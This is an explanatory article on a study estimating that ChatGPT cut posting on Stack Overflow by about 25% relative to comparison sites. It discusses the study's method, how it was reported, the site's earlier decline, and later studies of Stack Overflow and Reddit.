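# The study of ChatGPT and Stack Overflow's decline by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs: reception and later debate

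## What did the study find, and how was it reported?

Stack Overflow, which opened in 2008, is the largest public website where programmers ask and answer technical questions. On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that can answer many of the same questions in private. Within six months, posting on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 questions and answers a week to about 40,000. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs estimated how much of that fall ChatGPT had caused. Their main estimate is a 25% drop within six months, relative to four comparable sites.

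Stack Overflow users post questions tagged by subject, often a programming language, and several people may answer each one. Other users vote questions and answers up or down. Upvotes earn the author reputation points, and votes also affect how high a post ranks in users' feeds and in search engines. A good record on the site can help a programmer find work. The archive, which held 58 million posts by June 2023, is a digital public good, meaning online information that anyone can use for free and that does not run out with use. Language models such as ChatGPT learn from large amounts of public text, including Stack Overflow's, so a chatbot that draws programmers away from the site also cuts the supply of new text for later models. That supply has since shrunk to very little, with users adding only 1,304 questions in July 2026 to an archive of more than 24 million, according to *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少*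 (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu.

### How the authors made the estimate

The study used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change at an affected site with the change over the same period at sites that should have been affected little. A simple before-and-after count would have been misleading because posting on Stack Overflow had been declining for years and also varies from week to week with holidays and other events. In a hypothetical example, if posting fell by 30% at the affected site and by 10% elsewhere, the relative fall would be about 22%, because the affected site kept 70% of its posts while the others kept 90%.

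Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose two mathematics sites and two programming sites as a baseline. Mathematics Stack Exchange takes university-level questions and MathOverflow takes research-level ones; both belong to Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. The free version of ChatGPT was poor at mathematics in early 2023, scoring in the bottom fifth on advanced high-school exams, so it was an unlikely substitute for either site. Russian Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault cover programming, but their users live mostly where OpenAI does not officially offer ChatGPT. Some of them reach it through a VPN, which hides a user's location, but the researchers reasoned that the extra trouble would slow adoption.

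They counted posts, meaning questions and answers together, for each site and week from January 2022 to the end of May 2023. That gave them 48 weeks before the release and 25 after it. They started in 2022 to keep out the surge in posting during the Covid pandemic in 2020 and the return to trend in 2021. Then they fitted this equation:

log(Postsₚₜ) = αₚ + λₜ + β × Treatedₚₜ + εₚₜ

Here p stands for a site and t for a week. The constant αₚ differs by site and accounts for Stack Overflow being many times larger than the others. The constant λₜ differs by week and accounts for anything that affects all five sites at once, such as Christmas. Treatedₚₜ equals one for Stack Overflow from the week of November 27, 2022 onward and zero otherwise, and εₚₜ is the error term. The coefficient β is the average gap that opened between Stack Overflow and the comparison sites after the release. Reading that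 gap as the effect of ChatGPT requires parallel trends, the assumption that all five sites would have changed at the same rate without ChatGPT.

### The average, the endpoint and the questions

The estimate of β was −0.163. Because the equation uses logarithms, this means that posting on Stack Overflow over the whole six months was on average 15% lower (1 − e^(−0.163)) than expected from the comparison sites. The standard error is 0.0584, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.277 to −0.049, or a fall of between 5% and 24%. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with no effect, but they are compatible with quite a small one. The interval also accounts only for statistical noise. If something else affected Stack Overflow alone in the same months, the estimate includes that effect too.

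The 25% comes from a second version of the equation, which replaces the single β with a separate coefficient for each week. Each coefficient measures the gap relative to the week just before the release. A steady decline began about eight weeks after ChatGPT appeared, and the gap had levelled off at around 25% by the end of April 2023, around when traffic to ChatGPT peaked. The 15% is lower because it averages over months when people were still taking up the chatbot.

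Neither number describes questions alone. When del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ran the regression on questions only, they estimated a fall of 10% (coefficient −0.105, standard error 0.0597). The same calculation as before gives a range from a 20% fall to a 1% rise, and the result is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. Since posts as a whole fell by 15%, answers must have fallen by more than questions. The estimate for questions is more relevant to whether programmers stopped asking in public, but it is also statistically weaker.

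The authors call 25% a lower bound on ChatGPT's effect. ChatGPT probably took some posts from the comparison sites too, which would narrow the measured gap. Posts that people wrote with ChatGPT and put on Stack Overflow would also hide part of the effect, although the site banned them within a week of ChatGPT's release. Posting kept falling after May 2023, though more slowly, and was down to about 30,000 posts a week a year later. The authors did not extend their comparison over that year because capable chatbots had become available in Russia and China and newer models had become much better at mathematics, so the comparison sites were no longer a reliable baseline.

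The 25% estimate could be too high if Stack Overflow was already losing ground to the other four sites for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. But the result held when the researchers began the data in 2019, when they left out the Russian and Chinese sites, and when they allowed each site its own trend.

### Votes, languages and the developer survey

The researchers also tested whether ChatGPT had replaced only weak questions, which would make the fall in posting matter less. They measured each post's score, its upvotes minus its downvotes, five weeks after it appeared, and classed posts with a positive score as good, those with a negative score as bad and those at zero as neutral. The share of bad questions stayed flat, when it should have dropped if ChatGPT had been replacing them. The share of good questions rose slightly for a while, at the expense of neutral ones, and the mix of answers did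 not change. A difference-in-differences regression on votes also showed no effect.

The authors admitted that votes are a rough measure of quality and left open whether the remaining questions had become harder. A later paper, *Stack Overflow is not dead yet*, found that questions became longer and more difficult after ChatGPT's release. That fits with stable votes, since users may give hard questions no more votes than they used to give easy ones. Duplicate questions are a smaller worry because they make up only about 3% of posts.

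The comparison across programming languages is better evidence that ChatGPT caused the decline. For each of 69 languages and related tools, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues fitted a straight trend to weekly posts, adjusted for the season, and measured how much the slope changed after ChatGPT's release. Nearly all the changes were downward, with Python and JavaScript among the largest. The authors then compared these changes with the number of projects in each language on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, as a proxy for how much material ChatGPT had learned from. Languages with more projects lost more posts (a correlation of −0.45), as one would expect if people switched to the chatbot where it was most useful. How much a language's programmers were paid made no visible difference. Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's interface for computing on graphics cards, rose slightly, though not significantly,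 which the authors attributed to growing interest in AI. This part of the analysis includes no outside sites, because they do not use the same tags, so it can rank languages against each other but cannot measure how far Stack Overflow as a whole would have fallen without ChatGPT.

Finally, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs studied individual developers, using a May 2023 survey in which Stack Overflow asked 89,184 developers which AI tools they had used regularly over the past year. The researchers compared ChatGPT users with non-users of similar age, education, experience, job, country and programming language. ChatGPT users were 0.8 percentage points (2.7% in relative terms) less likely to contribute to Stack Overflow every week. They were also less likely to visit daily.

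These differences are statistically significant but very small. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of developers used AI tools in the 2023 survey and 79% in 2025. Even if all of that 44% had used ChatGPT, a 2.7% lower rate of weekly contribution among them would reduce the number of weekly contributors by little more than 1%. The authors think the survey understates the effect, which is plausible, because Stack Overflow recruited respondents mainly through its own channels and people who had drifted away were less likely to see it. But they also say that a one-time survey cannot establish cause. The survey result is in the same direction as the main estimate but does not account for its size.

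The baseline is also uncertain because nobody knows how far the official bans kept Russian and Chinese programmers from using ChatGPT. When Italy blocked the chatbot in 2023, use of VPNs and similar tools there jumped.

### What changed after the preprint

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) had estimated an average fall of 16% in a preprint, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, released fourteen months before the journal version. The preprint used data from January 2019 onward, and its main equation gave each site its own linear trend. For the 2024 study, they shortened the period, moved the site trends to a robustness check and replaced the inverse hyperbolic sine of the counts with a logarithm, which behaves almost identically for large numbers. They also added the developer survey and a breakdown by users' experience.

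| Version | What it counts | Coefficient (standard error) | Average fall | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 preprint | All posts | −0.170 (0.0607) | 16% | 5% to 25% fall |
| 2023 preprint | Questions | −0.112 (0.0619) | 11% | 21% fall to 1% rise |
| 2024 study | All posts | −0.163 (0.0584) | 15% | 5% to 24% fall |
| 2024 study | Questions | −0.105 (0.0597) | 10% | 20% fall to 1% rise |
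| 2024 study | Weekday posts | −0.151 (0.0613) | 14% | 3% to 24% fall |

The estimates hardly changed between the preprint and the 2024 paper. (The preprint's text gives 12% for questions, but its coefficient converts to 11%.) But the figure in the abstract changed from 16%, the average decline, to 25%, the decline by the end of the period. The preprint already gave the 25% in its results, and the authors reported both figures and named the comparison sites when they summarized it for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in August 2023. The 2024 paper moved the average to the body.

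### Press coverage

The paper's abstract mentions the comparison sites, but in the Significance Statement below it the authors left them out and wrote that "ChatGPT has led to a 25% drop in activity on Stack Overflow". The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna where del Rio-Chanona and Wachs hold posts, used almost the same words as the title of its September 2024 press release. INET Oxford's *ChatGPT led to a 25% drop in activity on Stack Overflow* is a copy of that release. The release's opening paragraph compares Stack Overflow with similar platforms where access to ChatGPT is restricted, but omits the two mathematics sites. It also refers to "user activity", which a reader could easily take to mean visits, although the authors counted posts. The release includes neither the 15% average nor the 10% figure for questions.

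TechRadar's *Could AI finally bring an end to Reddit's SEO dominance?* followed the release closely but went further. It reported a 25% decline in user activity and added that the drop "was not observed" on similar sites with restricted access. The study had found only that posting fell more on Stack Overflow than on the comparison sites. Posts on Stack Overflow fell by about a third, or by a quarter relative to those sites, which suggests that they lost some posts too. The headline is about Reddit, which the study did not cover, although its second half is more carefully worded, stating that researchers "correlate" ChatGPT with the decline.

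The researchers' own universities and institutes were not much more careful. Wachs's summary for a Hungarian research institute, *The Impact of Large Language Models on Knowledge Sharing*, gave a 25% decline in the subtitle and mentioned the comparison with Stack Overflow's Russian and Chinese counterparts only in the text. It also mixed the survey with the main estimate, so that the difference-in-differences model seems to show that ChatGPT users post less, although the model contains no information about who used ChatGPT. Corvinus University of Budapest's *A recent Corvinus study highlights a new AI Paradox* (2024) included all the comparison sites but gave the reduction "over the study period" as 25% instead of 15%. A second release for the same university, BlueSky Education's *AI decreases human-generated content, limiting data for training AI*, included no figures or comparison sites,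 and the trade site DevOps Online ran it almost word for word.

Other coverage looks thin, and no large news organisation appears to have reported the study, though some wrote about the decline. In 2025 The Economist's *Artificial Intelligence is killing the web. Can anything save it?* noted that Stack Overflow was getting fewer questions, but its source was an interview with the company's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, and it did not mention the study's estimate. Later articles tended to use raw counts from Data Explorer, Stack Exchange's public database tool. In *Stack Underflow*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Tangermann described an "extinction-level event" and reported that monthly questions fell from over 21,000 in January 2025 to 3,607 that December. These counts exclude answers and have no baseline to show how many questions would have disappeared anyway, so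 they neither confirm nor update the 25% estimate.

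## Was Stack Overflow already declining before ChatGPT?

Stack Overflow had been shrinking for about five years when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Users asked fewer questions in 2017 than in 2016, and apart from a rise during the pandemic the yearly total kept falling. Many developers therefore object that ChatGPT did not cause the decline. In their 2024 study, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs asked whether posting fell further after November 2022 than it would have without ChatGPT, not why the site began to shrink. ChatGPT could have reduced posting further even though the site was already losing users.

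### Posting up to November 2022

The site grew quickly at first, from 17,779 questions in March 2009 to 99,345 in March 2011 and 203,607 in March 2014, its busiest month. These counts come from Data Explorer, and the software engineer Theodore R. Smith, writing as hopeseekr, published the full monthly series in *StackOverflow Dec 2024 stats*. A separate count by huizhou92, in *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, gives 207,189 for March 2014. Both counts leave out questions that users or moderators later deleted, which may be why ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* puts the peak at more than 250,000.

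Adding up Smith's monthly counts gives these totals:

| Year | Questions (millions) | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2.08 | +5% |
| 2015 | 2.14 | +3% |
| 2016 | 2.15 | 0% |
| 2017 | 2.06 | −4% |
| 2018 | 1.84 | −11% |
| 2019 | 1.72 | −6% |
| 2020 | 1.81 | +6% |
| 2021 | 1.51 | −17% |
| 2022 | 1.32 | −12% |

The rise in 2020 came from the first lockdowns, when programmers could no longer ask a colleague in person. Monthly questions rose from 141,927 in February to 182,361 in May. By October they were below their October 2019 level, and in 2021 they fell more steeply than in any previous year. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues counted answers as well as questions. Their series fell 45%, from about 110,000 posts a week in 2016 to about 60,000 in 2022, while questions alone fell by about 38%.

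Commentators give very different dates for the start of the decline. Gergely Orosz has given two in his newsletter for software engineers, The Pragmatic Engineer. In *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* (2025), he wrote that questions had been falling since about June 2020. Four months later, in *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025), he put the start at 2014. The counts are much the same in both articles. The busiest month was in 2014, and questions began to drop from their pandemic peak in June 2020.

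The yearly totals held steady until 2016 and then fell for three years before the pandemic, so neither date fits them well. Breunig's *StackOverflow's LLM-Accelerated Decline* dates the decline to 2017, and huizhou92 dates it to March 2018. Both dates fit better. RedMonk (2025), an analyst firm that counts only questions about its 20 top-ranked programming languages, also found a peak in 2016.

The number of questions on Stack Overflow was already declining before ChatGPT's release, but it fell roughly twice as fast afterward. From January to May 2022, users asked 14% fewer questions than in the same months of 2021. From January to May 2023, they asked 30% fewer than a year before.

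### What developers blame

Most developers who write about the decline blame how the site treats people who ask questions. Users can close a question they consider unclear, off-topic or a duplicate, and nobody can then answer it. Orosz recalls that moderators started closing more questions, and faster, in 2014, and that he stopped asking around then. Smith, who ranks in the top 1% of contributors, asked one question in 2024, and it was closed almost immediately.

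The company has accepted part of this criticism. Stack Overflow (2018) admitted in a blog post that too many people found the site "hostile or elitist", especially new programmers, women and people of color. Skeet (2018), one of the site's best-known contributors, described in *Stack Overflow Culture* how this can happen even when everybody is polite. He imagined a user who improves an unclear question and then sees it closed as a duplicate. The user has learned something and has a link to the answer, but may well leave thinking that the site belongs to "traffic cop" moderators who enjoy their power. Slashdot's *How Stack Overflow's Reputation System Led To Its Own Downfall* summarizes an InfoWorld article that blames the reputation points, which at first attracted contributors but later harmed the site as it came to govern itself.

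Defenders of strict closing reply that it serves the people who search the site, who far outnumber those who post. In a January 2026 thread on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one defender compared Stack Overflow to Wikipedia. On this view, each question should have a single page that collects the best answers, and open duplicates would scatter them. The commenter also wrote, "We do not care that people don't want to come and ask new questions." Bill Karwin, a contributor since 2008, gave a more practical reason in the comments under hopeseekr's figures. He said that at its peak the site received over 7,000 questions a day, or 100 to 200 for every person who regularly answered them, so the answerers became brief and impatient.

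Moderation alone does not explain the timing well. If stricter closing began in 2014, it took about three years to show up in the totals. Another commenter on Hacker News argued that moderation had always been poor and that the change around 2016 was greater competition, as Google increasingly led programmers to answers on Reddit. Breunig points to chat groups on Discord and Slack, where beginners got a friendlier reception. Orosz adds that the company stopped improving its product and offered nothing to match these groups or video tutorials. These accounts are plausible, but they rest on personal experience, and none of these writers measured how many users left for each reason.

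Some developers think the site ran out of common questions to ask. Karwin objected that, if so, duplicates would have made up a much larger share of new questions. He said their share had risen, but by far too little to explain the decline.

Hostile moderation and ChatGPT can both help explain Stack Overflow's decline in 2023. A programmer may have disliked the site for years but kept posting there because nothing else worked as well. If that programmer left when ChatGPT arrived, the departure counts as an effect of ChatGPT in the study's sense, because it would not have happened then without the chatbot. Hostile moderation helps explain why so many people were ready to switch.

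Conflicts between the company and its volunteers also predate ChatGPT. According to huizhou92, in September 2019 the company removed the moderator Monica Cellio, who had questioned an unpublished code of conduct, and 20 of its 600 or so moderators protested. A larger strike followed in June 2023, after the company privately told moderators to stop acting against posts they suspected were AI-generated. In *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) traced the strike to grievances that went back years, with the AI policy as the trigger. The strike cannot have affected the 2024 study's estimate, because the data end in May 2023.

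*The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) says that AI accelerated Stack Overflow's decline but was not its only cause, which fits the counts. But it gets the chronology wrong, because its evidence for a decline "before" AI is that the company laid off 28% of its staff in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT's release.

### The 2023 dispute over traffic

The debate over the causes of Stack Overflow's decline became public in 2023 through data on visits to the site, which the 2024 study did not use. In April, the web analytics firm Similarweb published *Stack Overflow is ChatGPT Casualty*, which estimated that visits in March were 13.9% lower than a year earlier. Despite the headline, the firm also reported that visits had been falling since the beginning of 2022, by an average of 6% year on year, and suggested that GitHub Copilot might be part of the reason. Copilot suggests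 code inside a programmer's editor and runs on the same OpenAI language model as ChatGPT.

On July 24, ten days after the date on the 2023 preprint, the machine learning engineer Ayhan Fuat Çelik published a much more dramatic graph in *The Fall of Stack Overflow*. Çelik (2023) used statistics that the company showed only to members with more than 25,000 reputation points. He reported that the site had lost about 50% of its traffic in a year and a half, and that questions, answers and votes had also fallen by about half. He then lowered the traffic figure to 35%, because a change to the site's Google Analytics cookie around May 2022 accounted for some of the apparent loss. Tsai quotes both figures in *The Mess at Stack Overflow*.

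In August, Stack Overflow (2023) replied that even 35% was far too high. Google Analytics had recorded the activity of fewer visitors after the cookie change, and in September 2022 the company had moved to a new version of the software without updating the page that Çelik used. By the company's own count, traffic in 2023 was about 5% lower than in 2022. In April it was down about 14%, which the company thought was likely due to developers trying OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March. Orosz reported in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are reports of StackOverflow’s fall greatly exaggerated?* that, according to the company, visits from search engines were down 14% on the year.

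The company was probably closer to the truth about traffic than Çelik. Its 5% is similar to the average of 6% from Similarweb, which makes its own estimates. The cookie change also weakens the argument of another developer, quoted by Tsai, that the most drastic drop came in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. Monthly question counts, which do not depend on cookies, show no sudden break that spring, with 112,689 questions in April and 111,604 in August.

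But the company's reply did not address the other half of Çelik's claim. Data Explorer shows that monthly questions fell by 46% between January 2022 and June 2023. A contributor pointed out under the Stack Overflow post that counts of questions, answers and votes come from the company's own database, not Google Analytics. The contributor put the fall at over 70% since May 2020, though starting from that month, the pandemic peak, makes the fall look larger. The company admitted to Orosz that question-and-answer activity was down.

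A 5% fall in visits is consistent with a 25% fall in posts because most visitors never post. They arrive from a search engine, read an answer that someone may have written ten years ago, and leave. These visits continue as long as the archive is useful and Google ranks it highly, even if nobody adds to it. People post a new question when the archive does not cover their problem and they are willing to write it up and wait, and a chatbot gives them an immediate alternative. In April 2023, when traffic was down about 14%, users asked 39% fewer questions than in April 2022. Orosz expects traffic to follow eventually as the answers go out of date.

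### Can the earlier decline explain the study's result?

The simplest check is to extend Stack Overflow's earlier trend. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimate that weekly posts were falling by about 7,000 a year before ChatGPT's release. At that rate, they would have fallen from 60,000 to about 56,500 in the six months after the release. They actually fell to 40,000, 29% below the trend. If the earlier decline had been twice as fast, the shortfall would still be about 25%.

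Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs overstated this contrast when they wrote that the drop represents "more than 5 years worth of deceleration in just half a year". At the old rate of 7,000 a year, a fall of 20,000 would take about three years (20,000 ÷ 7,000 ≈ 2.9). They may have been comparing speeds, since 20,000 in half a year is 40,000 a year, or 5.7 times the old rate. The same sentence is in the 2023 preprint. The mistake does not affect the regressions.

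An earlier decline also does not bias the study's main comparison, as long as the other four sites were declining at the same rate. If all five sites had been losing 12% of their posts each year, their relative sizes would have stayed the same and the estimated effect would have been zero.

The estimate overstates ChatGPT's effect if Stack Overflow was already shrinking faster than the comparison sites. The main regression compares average posting before and after the release, and the midpoints of those two periods are about eight months apart. A site whose weekly posts fall by 7,000 a year would lose nearly 5,000 weekly posts in that time, or about 8% of its volume. If the comparison sites had not been shrinking, the existing decline would account for about half of the study's 15% average effect.

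Site-specific trends are meant to remove this error by giving each site its own slope, so that the estimate captures only a departure from that slope after November 2022. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had included them in the preprint's 16% estimate. For the 2024 study they based each site's trend on its change in posting between 2018 and ChatGPT's release, and the result held again. They also estimated the gap between Stack Overflow and the other sites separately for weeks before the release, 100 of them in the preprint. If Stack Overflow had been steadily declining relative to the other sites, the gap would have shrunk toward zero as the release approached. They judged that posting on the sites had followed similar trends.

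The starting date also matters. The 2024 study uses the 48 weeks before the release, which is too short to separate a trend from seasonal ups and downs. Starting in January 2019 gives almost four years of data but includes the temporary rise in questions during the pandemic. The number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by about 8% a year between 2019 and 2022, but by about 15% a year between 2020 and 2022. A straight trend line through the whole period may therefore be too shallow, and the estimate for ChatGPT could include some of the steeper recent decline, depending on whether the comparison sites had a similar pandemic rise. The two windows have different weaknesses but produce nearly the same estimate, so a gradual earlier decline is unlikely to explain most of the result.

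A separate event that affected only Stack Overflow in the same months is harder to exclude. Researchers often test for this by running the same regression on each comparison site, as if it had been the affected one, to see how unusual the real result is. With only five sites that test is weak, because Stack Overflow would show the largest fall by chance one time in five. Leaving out the Russian and Chinese sites removes the doubts about bans and VPNs, but it leaves only the two mathematics sites for comparison, and a slump in programming work, for instance, would not affect those.

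Two of the rival explanations for the sudden fall, hostility to beginners and a loss of search traffic, fit the study's details poorly. Either one should have reduced posts by first-time users the most. When del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with three of the sites, they found that these posts fell the least, by 8%, against about 22% for users with between 1 and 100 earlier posts and 15% for those with more. They acknowledge, however, that other researchers using a different method found a sharp drop among new users.

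Copilot is a more serious rival explanation. Visits to its free-trial page more than tripled between February and March 2023, to over 800,000, according to Similarweb, and it competes with Stack Overflow but not with mathematics sites. The larger fall in posts about popular programming languages does not distinguish Copilot's effect from ChatGPT's, since Copilot also learned from public code. Copilot may therefore have caused some of the 25% fall, which would make the estimate too high for ChatGPT alone, though the fall would still be due to language models.

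## Did later studies find the same on Stack Overflow and elsewhere?

Later studies also found that Stack Overflow received fewer questions after ChatGPT's release, and most of their estimates are close to those of del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs. The later findings conflict on Reddit, a large network of discussion forums, and on whether newcomers or experienced users left Stack Overflow first.

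### Estimates for Stack Overflow

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, counted questions on Stack Overflow's 50 most popular topics from October 2022 to mid-March 2023. They compared the change after ChatGPT's release with the change at the same point a year earlier, instead of using other sites as a baseline. For example, if questions had fallen by 5% over the first winter and by 20% over the second, they would have attributed the extra fall to ChatGPT. Their method avoids the doubts about how many Russian and Chinese programmers were using ChatGPT.

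The article graphs its estimates for questions but gives no average figure. In a column for Communications of the ACM, the authors wrote that weekly questions had fallen by more than 10% per topic by late March 2023. In slides for a talk, Burtch and colleagues gave about 15%, or 150 fewer questions per topic each week. The 2024 study's estimate for questions alone was 10%. Burtch's figures may be higher because they cover only popular topics, where the 2024 study also found the largest falls.

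The method works if seasonal patterns are stable from year to year, as Burtch, Lee and Chen explain in an earlier version of the paper, *The Consequences of Generative AI for UGC and Online Community Engagement* (2023). Ibrahim and Zaki object in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) that it leaves long-running trends in the estimate. This is only partly right, because a steady decline cancels out. A site that loses 1% of its questions every month does so in both winters. The estimate is too high only if the decline was already speeding up, and on Stack Overflow questions fell more slowly in 2022 than in 2021. A bigger weakness is that the method cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from that of anything else that was new that winter.

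Burtch and colleagues estimated ChatGPT's effect on visits to Stack Overflow with a method called synthetic control. An algorithm chose sites from the 1,000 most popular and weighted them so that their combined daily traffic tracked Stack Overflow's from September 2022 until ChatGPT's release. The combined traffic after the release was then used to predict Stack Overflow's traffic without ChatGPT. Actual visits were about 1 million a day, or 12%, lower than predicted. With so many sites to choose from and only three months to match, a close fit before the release is easy to get, so it is weak evidence that the prediction stayed accurate afterward.

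In their 2024 study, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues say that Burtch and colleagues used synthetic control to estimate that posting fell by roughly 20% within 15 weeks. But Burtch and colleagues used synthetic control only for visits, and they do not mention a 20% fall in posting in their text.

Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*, made their comparison within Stack Overflow. Ibrahim and Zaki report that Xue and colleagues estimated an average fall of 14%, reaching 27.9% over time. A 2023 conference version of the study had estimated 2.6%. Such a large revision suggests that the result depends heavily on the data or method. Comparisons within the site may also understate the total effect, because ChatGPT probably took some questions from every part of it.

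Ibrahim and Zaki also cite a 2025 study by Quinn and Gutt that reported an 18.2% fall among casual users. This is a weaker check on the Stack Overflow estimate because it covers one group of users and, as Kaye says in *Complex questions still need people, not machines, researchers find*, the data came from Stack Exchange, the wider network.

| Study | What it counts | Compared with | Estimated change |
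|---|---|---|---|
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Stack Overflow questions and answers | Four other sites, same weeks | −15% on average, −25% after six months |
| Burtch and colleagues | Stack Overflow questions, 50 topics | Same months a year earlier | About −15% |
| Xue and colleagues | Stack Overflow questions | Within Stack Overflow | −14% on average |
| Burtch and colleagues | Posts in Reddit developer communities | Same months a year earlier | No detectable fall |
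| Gao and Hahn | Posts per member in 17 Reddit advice communities | Same months a year earlier | −8.3% |
| Ibrahim and Zaki | Posts in 26 Reddit information communities | 90 hobby communities, same months | +5.1% (not significant) |

### Did people stop asking on Reddit?

Burtch and colleagues repeated their year-on-year comparison for Reddit communities on the same programming topics and found no fall. This makes it less likely that Stack Overflow's losses came from programmers having less work that winter, since they should then have posted less on Reddit too. However, some people may have moved from Stack Overflow to Reddit, and their posts could have hidden a fall there.

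Gao and Hahn (2025) found a fall in posting in 17 Reddit communities where people ask for advice. Ibrahim and Zaki report it as 0.227 fewer posts a day per 10,000 members, which is 8.3% of the average. Dividing by members could affect the result, because the rate falls when membership grows faster than the number of posts, even if the number of posts is steady.

Ibrahim and Zaki studied 26 communities where a chatbot could plausibly answer people's questions, such as those for legal advice, personal finance and technical support. They used 90 hobby communities as a baseline, including knitting and houseplants, where people mostly share projects and photos. They compared the period from December 2021 to May 2022 with the same six months a year later. Posts in the information communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, with a 95% confidence interval from a 3.4% fall to a rise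 of about 14%. This interval includes no change but excludes a fall as large as Gao and Hahn's.

They then ran the same comparison at 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could not have had any effect. For the information communities, these placebo estimates averaged almost exactly zero, which suggests that the hobby communities were a fair baseline. The check mattered more for six communities devoted to idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive. Their posts had been falling by about 18% a year relative to the hobby communities since well before ChatGPT's release, so the 18.3% fall after it is not clear evidence of substitution.

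Ibrahim and Zaki calculated beforehand that their study could reliably detect only a fall of about 14% or more. They can exclude smaller falls because the estimate happened to be positive. Only three of the 26 communities are specifically about programming, so the study adds little to Burtch's result for developers.

AI-written posts could also have replaced human ones and kept the totals steady. To test this, Ibrahim and Zaki ran 274,411 posts through software that estimates how machine-like a text is. Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, the share of AI-written posts rose by an estimated 2 to 3 percentage points more in the information communities than in the hobby ones. That gap would have had to be about 5.1 points to make an 8.3% fall possible again. The margins of error are wide, and some extend past 5.1 points. Comments showed no extra rise, although the software could not recognize comments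 from some newer models.

Between 2021–22 and 2024–25, posts in the information communities rose 24% relative to posts in the hobby communities. This does not show that ChatGPT increased posting, because Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024 and introduced AI summaries in its search results that May, and both could have changed how many people reached Reddit.

Ibrahim and Zaki argue that preexisting trends like the one in the curiosity communities could explain why published estimates differ so much. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had already chosen their four comparison sites because AI could not easily replace them, so Ibrahim and Zaki overstate their case when they say that no earlier study had used such a baseline from the same months. They treat the declines on Stack Overflow as a difference between platforms, which need not contradict their own result.

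### Why might Reddit have held up better?

Burtch and colleagues attribute the difference to social ties. They argue that people visit Stack Overflow for answers, which a chatbot can supply, but visit Reddit partly for the company. The subject alone cannot explain the difference, because they compared the same programming topics on both sites. But the two sites also differ in their rules, their audience and how people find them, and a comparison of two platforms cannot show which of these differences mattered.

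Bans on AI-written content provide some evidence for the social explanation. Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities*, studied 18 Stack Exchange sites that introduced such bans within about four months of ChatGPT's release. Questions rose by 13% on average compared with similar sites that had no ban. The increase occurred only on sites outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and was concentrated where users valued social interaction and where AI answers were less reliable. People seem to value a human reply in some settings, but reliability may matter as much as social interaction. Ma and colleagues also measured the effect of banning AI answers on a site, not the effect of ChatGPT's release.

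Ibrahim and Zaki's results fit the social explanation less well. If social ties were the main protection, the 26 information communities in their study should have been vulnerable, because people go there for facts. The 29 communities that offer emotional support, for example to people who are grieving or lonely, should have been the best protected. Posts in the support communities fell by 2% relative to the hobby communities, which is not statistically significant. At the placebo dates, however, the support communities had gained about 11% a year on average, so they did worse than usual after ChatGPT's release.

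This would fit a competing explanation discussed by Gao and Hahn, that people find it easier to confide in a machine that does not judge them. But the placebo estimates for the support communities vary so much that the slowdown could be due to chance, and Ibrahim and Zaki decline to choose between the two explanations.

They also suggest that the difference may arise because Stack Overflow's strict posting rules send people with borderline questions to a chatbot instead. This fits many developers' complaints about closed questions. It could also explain why posting did not decline in Reddit's programming communities, but none of these studies tested it directly.

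### Who stopped posting?

In the 2024 study, posts by new users fell least. The full breakdown, relative to three comparison sites, was:

| Author's earlier posts | Fall in posts | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None (new) | 8% | 1% to 15% |
| 1–10 (inexperienced) | 22% | 13% to 29% |
| 11–100 (experienced) | 22% | 15% to 29% |
| More than 100 (expert) | 15% | 10% to 20% |

Burtch and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They found that the average age of accounts asking questions rose after ChatGPT's release, and inferred that newer users were leaving. *Engagement or entanglement*, a study of a leading question-and-answer community, also found fewer questions and answers from users with less expertise.

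Different definitions could explain much of this conflict. The 2024 study counts someone who opened an account in 2015 but first posted in 2023 as new, while in Burtch's study the same person raises the average account age. Burtch and colleagues also looked only at people asking questions, whereas the 2024 study's main breakdown includes answers. The difference in study periods explains little, since Burtch's data end in March 2023 and the 2024 study's end in May.

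Another reason first posts can hold up while newcomers leave is that each user makes only one. If a newcomer asks one question and then switches to ChatGPT, their missing second and third posts lower the count for users with 1 to 10 earlier posts. The 22% fall in that group may therefore be partly a loss of recent newcomers.

A preprint that Du and colleagues released in August 2026 also found declines in participation on seven other Stack Exchange sites, according to SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026). On the Artificial Intelligence and Data Science sites, the share of newcomers still active a year later fell from 11.5% before ChatGPT to 6.0% after it. Among users with ten or more recorded interactions, the share who stayed did not change significantly. The share of people asking for the first time fell by similar amounts on all the sites, and Du and colleagues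 concluded that AI affects who returns more than who arrives.

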